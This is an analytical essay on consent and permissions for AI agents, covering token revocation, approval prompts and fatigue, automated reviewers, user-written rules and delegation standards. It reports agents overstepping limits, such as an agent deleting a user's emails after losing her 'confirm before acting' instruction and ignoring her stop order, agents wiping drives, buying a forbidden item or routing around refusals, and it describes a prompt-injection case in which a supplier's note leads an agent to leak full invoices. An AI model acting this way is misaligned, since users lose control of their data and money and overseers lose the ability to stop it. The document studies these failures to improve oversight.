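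Withdrawing an agent's permission is difficult partly for technical reasons. Agents prove their authority with tokens, digital credentials that a service checks before it does what the agent asks. In some designs, an agent can make a more limited copy of its token for another agent without contacting the issuer. This saves time, but leaves the issuer with no clear way to cancel the copies quickly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, describes revocation in these systems as "largely unsolved". The problem is milder in simpler systems, but a token may still stay valid for hours after the user withdraws her permission.

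Services can notify each other when a user revokes access, or the issuer can limit a token to a fixed number of operations, so that an agent that misses the notice soon loses the use of the token. These remedies are partial, since neither can erase information the agent has already shared, such as an address it gave to a restaurant.

But consent does not always have to be revocable. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, note that airline passengers ordinarily cannot withdraw once the plane starts to taxi. Nobody thinks this invalidates their consent, presumably because they know about it when they board. An agent's user, however, often doesn't know which step she cannot undo. A provider could fix much of this by having the agent stop and warn her before such a step, though this would add another prompt.

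### The argument from foreseeable scope

These difficulties suggest a general argument that consent cannot justify what agents do:

1. Consent is valid only if the person can foresee its scope.
2. A person who delegates an open-ended task cannot foresee the scope of what she is agreeing to.
3. So her consent does not authorize the particular acts that the agent chooses.

Medical researchers have had a similar dispute about biobanks, which store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has planned yet. Participants usually give "broad consent" to future research in general. According to *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, critics consider this consent invalid because it is not specific enough. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* also reports the complaint that participants have too little control, and the reply that forbidding broad consent would be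 paternalistic because some people find it acceptable.

The philosopher Neil Manson goes further in *The Scope of Consent* and argues that all consent is broad. Someone who lends a friend her camera doesn't know what pictures he will take, and he doesn't need to ask her before taking each one. She has permitted a type of act, which includes countless particular acts. Manson calls such consent "open-but-bounded". A biobank participant can permit research without knowing which studies will follow, but this does not permit the biobank to sell her data or give it to the police.

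If Manson is right, the first premise is true only when "scope" means the kinds of act a person permits. But the second premise is most plausible when "scope" means the particular acts. The argument therefore uses the word in two senses, and it fails for ordinary tasks such as booking the holiday, where the kinds of act were clear enough even though the fare was not.

The argument is stronger for tasks with hardly any limits. Kolt's user, who wants $100,000 turned into $1 million, cannot foresee even the kinds of act involved. The Tech Policy Press article draws a test for such cases from a DeepMind framework, under which an instruction grants a licence instead of defining a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. This is too strict as a test of consent, since people rarely specify anything formally, but it does identify the requests that should worry us most.

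Limits can also come from rules. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every act, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for agents. Inside the envelope the agent may act, at its edge the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. Because an agent often has to guess whether an act is covered, the proposal sets a threshold: the agent may perform an act *a* only if

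Pr(*a* meets every condition of the delegation) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) measures how serious the act is and the required probability α never falls as *R* rises. An agent might need to be 80% sure before choosing a seat and 99% sure before buying a fare it cannot refund. This gives the user a scope she can foresee, provided the probabilities are any good. Cheong and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence that language models are overconfident when they state how sure they are, so an agent could have a well-drawn envelope and still misjudge where its edge is.

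### Why it works with lawyers and friends

People validly authorize lawyers, brokers and assistants without foreseeing what they will do. Sheehan and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that only specific consent is valid, and give the example of asking a friend to order for you at a restaurant. But they say that a delegator needs different information from someone who agrees to a specific act. She should want to know how the other person will choose, what values will guide the choice and what it is meant to achieve.

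Someone who lets a friend choose dinner has this knowledge from knowing the friend, and little is at stake. With a lawyer, institutions make up for what the client doesn't know. A lawyer must be loyal, tell the client what matters, take care and follow lawful instructions, and one who fails can lose money, reputation and the right to practise. Biobanks have other substitutes for this knowledge. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* explains that broad consent differs from "blanket" consent because it comes with limits on the research and safeguards such as review by an ethics committee or a right to withdraw.

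Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents lack nearly all of this. An agent has no income or reputation to lose, and no profession has settled what a competent agent would do. A user also can't easily learn how her agent chooses, because agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Kolt doubts that monitoring and incentives, the usual remedies, will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

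The comparison is a little unfair to agents, because a provider has money and a reputation, and a law could hold it responsible for what its agent does. Cheong and colleagues reply that so many companies shape an agent's behaviour that it is hard to prove which of them caused a harm. That obstacle is serious, but it comes from present institutions, not from consent itself. A regular user may also learn her agent's habits much as she learns a friend's taste in food, at least until an update changes them.

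However, AI providers can't rely on the whole argument for biobanks. Sheehan and colleagues argue that researchers may set the terms partly because research needs expertise and benefits the public. They contrast this with a sandwich shop, where customers are the authority on what they want to eat. A user who asks an agent to book a holiday is much more like the sandwich shop customer, because the user is the authority on what kind of holiday they want.

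So a user's consent can cover an agent's particular acts when the user knows roughly what kinds of act to expect and has good reason to trust how the agent will choose among them. The holiday instruction probably covers buying the non-refundable fare, which was the way to keep within her budget, but probably not sharing her details with the booking site's "partners", which did nothing for her holiday.

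### Comparing the failures

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* expects that asking the user about every step, to settle uncertainty about the scope of their consent, would fail in the same way cookie banners did. It suggests that an agent learn what the user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path, but doesn't specify how large a departure should trigger a question.

Consent to an agent also covers other people no better than data consent does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but these people rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did.

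| Failure of data consent | With AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People do not read the terms | Carries over | Few users would have read the airline's terms themselves, so little changes when an agent accepts them. |
| People do not understand what they are agreeing to | Worse | Users understand the goal, but even the provider cannot list the acts in advance. |
| People agree because refusing seems pointless | Weaker | The user starts the task, wants the result and can often do the work herself. |
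| Design steers people's answers | Worse | A provider can influence what the agent buys and reports, as well as what the user clicks. |
| People face too many requests | Carries over | One task can involve many steps, and asking about each would recreate the cookie banner. |
| Companies ignore people's choices | Carries over | An agent can lose an instruction or follow a stranger's text instead. |
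| Harm comes from combining data | Worse | An agent can move data between services within a single task. |
| People cannot keep track of their data | Worse | The agent may involve services the user has never heard of, and revocation may not reach them. |
| One person's consent affects others | Worse | An agent can act on other people directly, for example by messaging them or sending off a friend's passport number. |

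## Do people exercise judgement when an agent asks permission?

When the holiday agent found the non-refundable fare, it could have stopped and asked the user before buying it. This kind of request, which asks the user to allow or refuse a single action, is called an approval prompt. By then the action is specific, so her consent no longer has to cover something she could not foresee. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 working agent systems they examined.

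A permission prompt helps only if the user thinks about it. The usual worry is approval fatigue, where users pay less attention after repeated prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who took up agents early. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

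In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic does not explain the rise, but it thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

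It is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether users are exercising judgement, because most requests are routine and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and users refuse 2% of the harmless ones for other reasons, such as preferring a different method. A user who also refuses every dangerous request will approve about 97% of requests overall, while a user who never notices danger and refuses 2% of everything will approve 98%.

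The share of permission requests that are dangerous is unknown, but it is probably small. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. This figure does not measure the share of dangerous requests, because some reversible actions are harmful and agents do not ask permission for everything they do. But it suggests that people could approve nearly every request and still be paying attention.

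### How many dangerous commands people catch

To measure attention, researchers need requests that people plainly ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

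The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In this test, human review added little to automated review. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

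These results deserve some suspicion because Anthropic sells the product and published them to support making automated review the default. The testers' own files were not at risk, and someone paid to get through a coding exercise may reasonably assume that the test environment is safe, though people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

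The August post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated reviewer would have blocked in the same test. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's March account reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its own staff were using, so the reviewer's high score probably doesn't come from blocking nearly everything.

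Anthropic found a similar gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model judged the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the argument about fatigue, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. But he also points out that the automated reviewer let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the reviewer stops prompt injection attacks.

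Even a very accurate automated reviewer would not exercise the user's judgement. It has to guess whether something she said earlier covers what the agent is about to do. In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged the consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that a person who already reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the automated reviewer.

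### Which requests people read

Surveys suggest that people closely review only some of what an agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

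Developers' careful habits with code did not carry over to approval prompts. A developer can return to code later, whereas an action such as opening a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished program. But developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were more careful than others about several of the riskiest actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that these comparisons give developers something concrete to check.

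The 61% figure is less worrying than it sounds because it includes developers who often approve just one type of action without scrutiny, which may be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions. The figures for single types are lower, ranging from 36% for using the internet or other connected services to 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Approving access to sensitive files without scrutiny is harder to justify.

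Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were unaware. The association persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps these developers watch the agent's work instead of reading its permission requests, but a one-time survey cannot show whether this is why.

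In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered detailed questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

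But people said they were more careful with some requests than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data or full control of the machine. These answers describe real judgement, but they probably overstate how well people exercise it. Anthropic's testers might have given similar answers before approving the dangerous command.

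### When the prompt leaves out the danger

Users can save their attention for the requests that deserve it only if they can tell at a glance which ones those are. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file has an ordinary name. Nothing in the prompt shows her that the report contains the full invoices, which she told the agent not to send.

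Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better permission prompt would help. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
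| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the shortest prompt, people approved harmless requests much more often than unsafe ones, so they were exercising some judgement. They also did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because reviewing requests was their whole task, they had only 12 to judge, and half of those were unsafe. Real users see unsafe requests much less often and are usually trying to do something else.

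Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take a user almost half an hour. McDonald and Cranor found the same problem with privacy policies.

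Poor prompts have contributed to real damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files or having flaws that would let them. Some agents had wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. (A few reports involved both.)

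In one permission prompt, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. A user who clicks "yes" has agreed to an installation. Her click may also satisfy the agent's permission rules, but it is hard to see how it authorizes code that nobody showed her.

People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful use, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often approval fails. They do suggest that users are not the main weak point. Zhong and colleagues found that mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs and restricts the agent contributed to 218. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss.

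### Asking about the plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. In its August post, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. The earlier caution applies here too, because plans may contain more to object to, and a user who rejects one may want only a small change. Still, users clearly do not approve everything Claude Code proposes.

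Plans are also closer to what users have opinions about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to work out who made each decision. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in while an agent was working because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

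Experienced users seem to change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the work that follows a user's message), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring.

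That seems plausible, though many interruptions have little to do with permission. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), and another 17% interrupted out of impatience with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

Users can also check an agent's work at selected points, instead of approving every step or checking only the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks where they should save the most time, based on how long the work takes to review and how much the user would have to redo after a mistake. In their experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their errors. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants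 preferred them. A participant's comment in an earlier interview study by the same team, "I'd rather do it myself," fairly summarizes the option of a prompt at every step, which the experiment did not test.

Zhou and colleagues were trying to save time, but an early check also has advantages for consent. Before the holiday agent bought anything, it could have told the user that it intended to buy a non-refundable fare, skip the insurance and open an airline account. She could then have weighed these choices against each other and against her budget. If she is asked about them one at a time, she may have to decide about the insurance after the agent has bought the fare that makes insurance worth having.

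A plan also makes it easier to refuse the right thing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether it was respecting the limits he had tried to set. An agent can look for a substitute when a user refuses a single action, so Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach.

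Users can approve an agent's plan, but agents do not always follow their plans. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe a gap between what a user asks for, what the agent plans and what it does. An agent may revise its plan when it meets an error or finds information missing. In the invoice example, a plan to send the auditor the totals would have looked fine, because the agent departed from it only after reading the supplier's note. The holiday agent's plan would not have mentioned the pre-ticked box either, because the agent discovered the box only when it reached the booking page.

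An agent therefore still needs to ask about some steps, mainly when it departs from the plan or is about to do something the user cannot undo and has not already approved. With fewer prompts, she would have more time to read each one, and the prompt could show the relevant earlier steps as well as the next action. But asking less often may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose which kinds of action an agent should ask about. Agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

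The case for plans is also less well tested than the case against constant prompts. Anthropic hid a dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts, but none of these studies tested how many people would notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan. Most users probably wouldn't read a plan as long as a privacy policy. If the plan is short and describes consequences that the user understands, her approval is good evidence that she has authorized the kinds of act it describes. Her approval of the fiftieth prompt in an afternoon is much weaker evidence, even though that prompt names the exact act.

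## Can permission be settled in advance?

A user who doesn't want to answer fifty prompts in an afternoon can make some decisions before the agent starts. The holiday user might forbid the agent to spend more than $3,000, or tell it to ask before giving anyone her passport number. How well this works depends partly on what stops the agent if it ignores these instructions.

### An instruction and an enforced limit

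*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with the case of Yue, who was Meta's AI safety director. She had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but it lost that instruction and began deleting messages from her real inbox. It carried on when she told it to stop.

Yue had not authorized the deletions. Only the AI model applied her instruction, so the instruction had no effect once the model lost it. An enforced limit works outside the model. If the mail service had refused each deletion until she confirmed it, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after losing the instruction. The case also shows that access is poor evidence of consent. Yue had connected the agent to her inbox to get suggestions, but that connection also let it delete her emails.

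South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, conclude that instructions in ordinary language are not reliable enough to be the only control on an agent. Terms such as "sensitive data" are vague, and an attacker can use prompt injection to override the instructions. The researchers would still let users give such instructions, but would also restrict which files, accounts and services the agent can reach, so that it cannot leak a file it has no access to even if it misreads what the user wrote.

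Providers can build in some limits for everyone, but people want different ones. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that an agent may send passport details only to recognized airlines. This would frustrate a user who books through a specialist travel service and would not satisfy one who never wants to share her passport details. They examined 21 research systems that let users set their own permissions. Twelve enforced these permissions predictably, with ordinary code or by asking the user, and twelve tried to reduce the work of setting them. None fully combined precisely defined rules, predictable enforcement and little work for the user.

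Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most offered a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users could barely control. They found no permission settings for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. The agent opened Gmail there without needing permission, although ChatGPT needed it elsewhere.

### Rules that users write themselves

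A standing rule is a permission set in advance for a kind of action, such as "never delete anything". In August 2026, Ting Yan tested whether such rules help ordinary users control an agent. In the test, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

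One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand and let eight run automatically. Participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the journey time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

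| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, stopping only 97 of 245 overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The adjusted gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, most of the required actions went ahead.

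The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133. "Go ahead" rules let through another 15, and "never" rules stopped 31.

When a rule settled the matter, it blocked 31 of 46 overreach actions, about two-thirds. That is slightly better than approving actions one by one, although people who choose "never" may be more cautious. The rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. A participant who chose "never" for everything would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. With only four broad categories, "ask" was often a sensible answer. The exception was private information, where "never" would have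 blocked nothing useful, but participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Nobody's own money or messages were at risk, and the day was short. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. The later recruitment probably did not create the result, because the gaps were slightly larger among the 94 people from the randomized stage, at 25 points compared with approving every action and 19 compared with automated review. However, only 16 of those 94 wrote rules, so these estimates are imprecise.

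The three designs also differed in several ways, so we can't tell why people who wrote rules approved so much. Perhaps they felt their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

Rules might save more time over longer use, since users set them once and benefit every day. But in practice, rules would also miss some of what they should block. In the experiment, Yan decided in advance which category each action belonged to, whereas a working system has to classify the actions itself. Yan built a classifier that reads the descriptions of an agent's tools, and with it a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it was supposed to block.

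Users also need to be able to change their minds. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner examined, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents mostly did better, but Michael and Roesner found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder once the user had granted it. The permission returned whenever the user reopened the session.

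### Approving what she never asked for

A user can authorize something she didn't originally ask for. If the holiday agent asks whether to add insurance for $12 and she says yes, she has authorized the insurance. Yan, however, counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even when the participant approves it. In the rules group, the assistant asked 31 people about phoning the airport to confirm the flight. All of them approved the call, and it is hard to see what they did wrong. Yan agrees that these approvals broke no rule, since "ask" left the decision to the user. So some of what the experiment counts as weak protection may be people accepting useful suggestions.

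That explanation works less well for more sensitive actions. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 35% of the people who were asked to approve each action agreed, compared with 74% of those it asked in the rules group. The gap is partly due to ten people in the rules group who had already banned access to private information and so were never asked. But even counting them, 19 of the 35 people in that group (54%) let the assistant read the messages. Approval seems to depend too much on how the permission system works to express a settled view about private messages.

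People also contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about several of the same actions. In the rules group, the assistant later requested permission 56 times for actions that the participant had said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered, but the study can't show whether they did.

I would treat approval of the insurance as fresh consent, because a user who sees the price and knows what insurance is has most of what she needs to decide. Approval to read private messages is weaker evidence of consent, since the risk depends on what the agent does with them afterwards. Letting every "yes" reopen the question is also risky, because a user may write a rule precisely because she expects to be hurried or distracted later, and an agent that keeps suggesting extras has many chances to ask her at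 such a moment.

### A permission that other companies can check

A user can also set limits for a single task and write them in a form that other companies' software can check. South and colleagues propose a system called authenticated delegation, which lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people log in through another company or give one service limited access to another. For the holiday, it would work roughly like this:

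1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. She or the agent's provider registers the agent there. The agent gets its own token, which can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, describes what the agent may do and gives an expiry date.
4. The agent presents these tokens to a booking site, which verifies them before letting it act.

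South and colleagues recommend that the booking service store the user's card securely and enforce the spending limit, so the agent never needs the card number. The user then doesn't have to type the number and the budget into a prompt and trust the agent not to misuse the card or overspend.

Someone still has to translate "a week by the sea for under $3,000" into rules a computer can apply. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model draft the rules and the user correct them, though they warn that she may miss errors, especially in long sets of rules. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Alibaba and Cisco, gives an example. A user tells an agent to "add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent turns "cheap" into a limit of $50, and a separate server shows the user this limit and an expiry time of 23:59. If she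 clicks to approve, the server issues a signed token containing the text she saw, a record of her click and the time. The shop then checks each request against the limit.

The user never mentioned $50, but she approved it, so the record is much better evidence of her consent than her original words. The translation can still go wrong. Liu and colleagues elsewhere suggest midnight to 6 a.m. as a possible meaning of "night", which does not match a permission that expires at 23:59. Their sample rule also checks only whether each transaction is under $50. If the holiday budget used the same kind of rule, the agent could spend $2,000 on flights and then $2,900 on a hotel, because each payment would be under $3,000.

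To enforce the total, someone has to connect payments to different companies. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a token that the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general.

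Luitel proposes giving each task its own reference number, which every company involved would record, and having the shop check the user's limits at checkout. A ban on buying would then stop the purchase even if the agent still had general access to the account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does some of this by recording the limits the user approved, but it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent breaks those limits. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require many agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records that connect across companies.

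Suppose all of this worked perfectly for the holiday. The records would show that the user approved a total of $3,000, that the agent was acting for her and that it spent $2,870 before the permission expired. They would not show whether she wanted a non-refundable fare, because the price limit applied to refundable and non-refundable fares alike. They would also reveal little about the insurance, because the agent declined it and there was no payment to check. She could have added rules about refunds, insurance and her passport number, but only if she had thought of them in advance.

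### A record of the terms

The $3,000 holiday comes from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), an article about an open standard for recording the contract terms that agents accept. The American Arbitration Association announced the standard in June 2026 in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, with Google and IBM among the founding contributors.

Under the protocol, a seller publishes its terms where an agent can find them. Before buying, the agent downloads the terms and checks their fingerprint, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint goes on record with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the holiday user later disputes the airline's cancellation fee, either side can recompute the fingerprint and prove which terms applied, so the airline cannot substitute a stricter version.

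PYMNTS reports that the protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that does not block or slow transactions, and adds that it does not make an agreement enforceable. The two accounts may differ because of a feature in a pre-launch draft. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* describes rules a buyer can give an agent, such as a spending cap or a requirement to get human approval before dealing with a new seller. The standard does not require buyers to have such a policy.

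The Legal Context Protocol proves what the terms were, but not that the user agreed to them. In the draft of *Level 1*, its most basic option, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase counts as having consented to them. This closely resembles the old practice of treating continued use of a website as agreement, except that the user doesn't visit the website.

At a higher level, the agent accepts the terms with a digital signature. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* treats this as the buyer's explicit consent, but leaves open whether the agent had authority to give it. Another part of the draft protocol warns that an agent could show a person a summary and then sign a different document. The signature would be valid but would not reflect what the person reviewed, so the draft requires the document shown and the document signed to be identical.

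One advantage agents have over people is that they can read the terms. McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading privacy policies would take a person 244 hours a year, but that is no obstacle for software. Under a buyer's policy, the agent could reject any contract that lasts longer than a year or sends disputes to a court in an unacceptable country. This would protect her better than clicking to accept terms that nobody reads, although she or someone she trusts would have to decide which terms to reject.

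### Predicting what the user would say

An agent might skip asking for permission because it can guess the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts which personal data a user would let an agent share. They asked 205 people to imagine training a future assistant and to decide what data it could share in situations related to areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Each person's decisions were fairly consistent within each kind of situation and often resembled those of other participants.

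The system uses both patterns. A language model extrapolates from a few of the user's past decisions, and a technique called collaborative filtering uses the answers of people who made similar decisions. Together, these methods predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, but it then left at least a quarter of the decisions unpredicted.

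An accuracy of 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always gave the more common answer would probably have been right about 70% of the time. That estimate is based on the precision of 92.8% and recall of 85.2% that Wu and colleagues also report. Without any of the user's past decisions, the system was right 66.9% of the time, although learning from one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%.

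The system also learns from people's mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access or too little, so correctly predicting a person's choice may only reproduce an error. In Yan's experiment, some participants first said "never" but then said "yes" when the assistant asked, so it is unclear which answer the system should predict. A system trained on approvals would learn the second answer, even if the first was more considered.

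Even a perfect prediction of what a user would agree to would not be consent on the accounts that Raz and Renzo describe, because she has neither done anything to give permission nor waived a claim in her own mind. She may not even know that there was a decision to make. Similarly, a neighbour who takes her car because he is rightly sure she would have lent it to him does not have her permission, though she may not mind much.

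Predictions can matter when asking is impossible. If a patient is unconscious, what she would have chosen may be the best guide to how to treat her. But the holiday user is awake and has a phone, so the only reason not to ask her is to save her time. That is a good reason when little is at stake, such as whether to give a restaurant her first name, but a poor one when the agent would be giving out her passport number.

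A better defence of prediction is that the user can consent to the system itself. Just as she might let a friend order dinner for her, she could authorize a prediction system's decisions, within limits she set, by switching it on knowing roughly how it works and that it gets about one answer in seven wrong. The predictions would then only determine how the system uses the authority she gave it.

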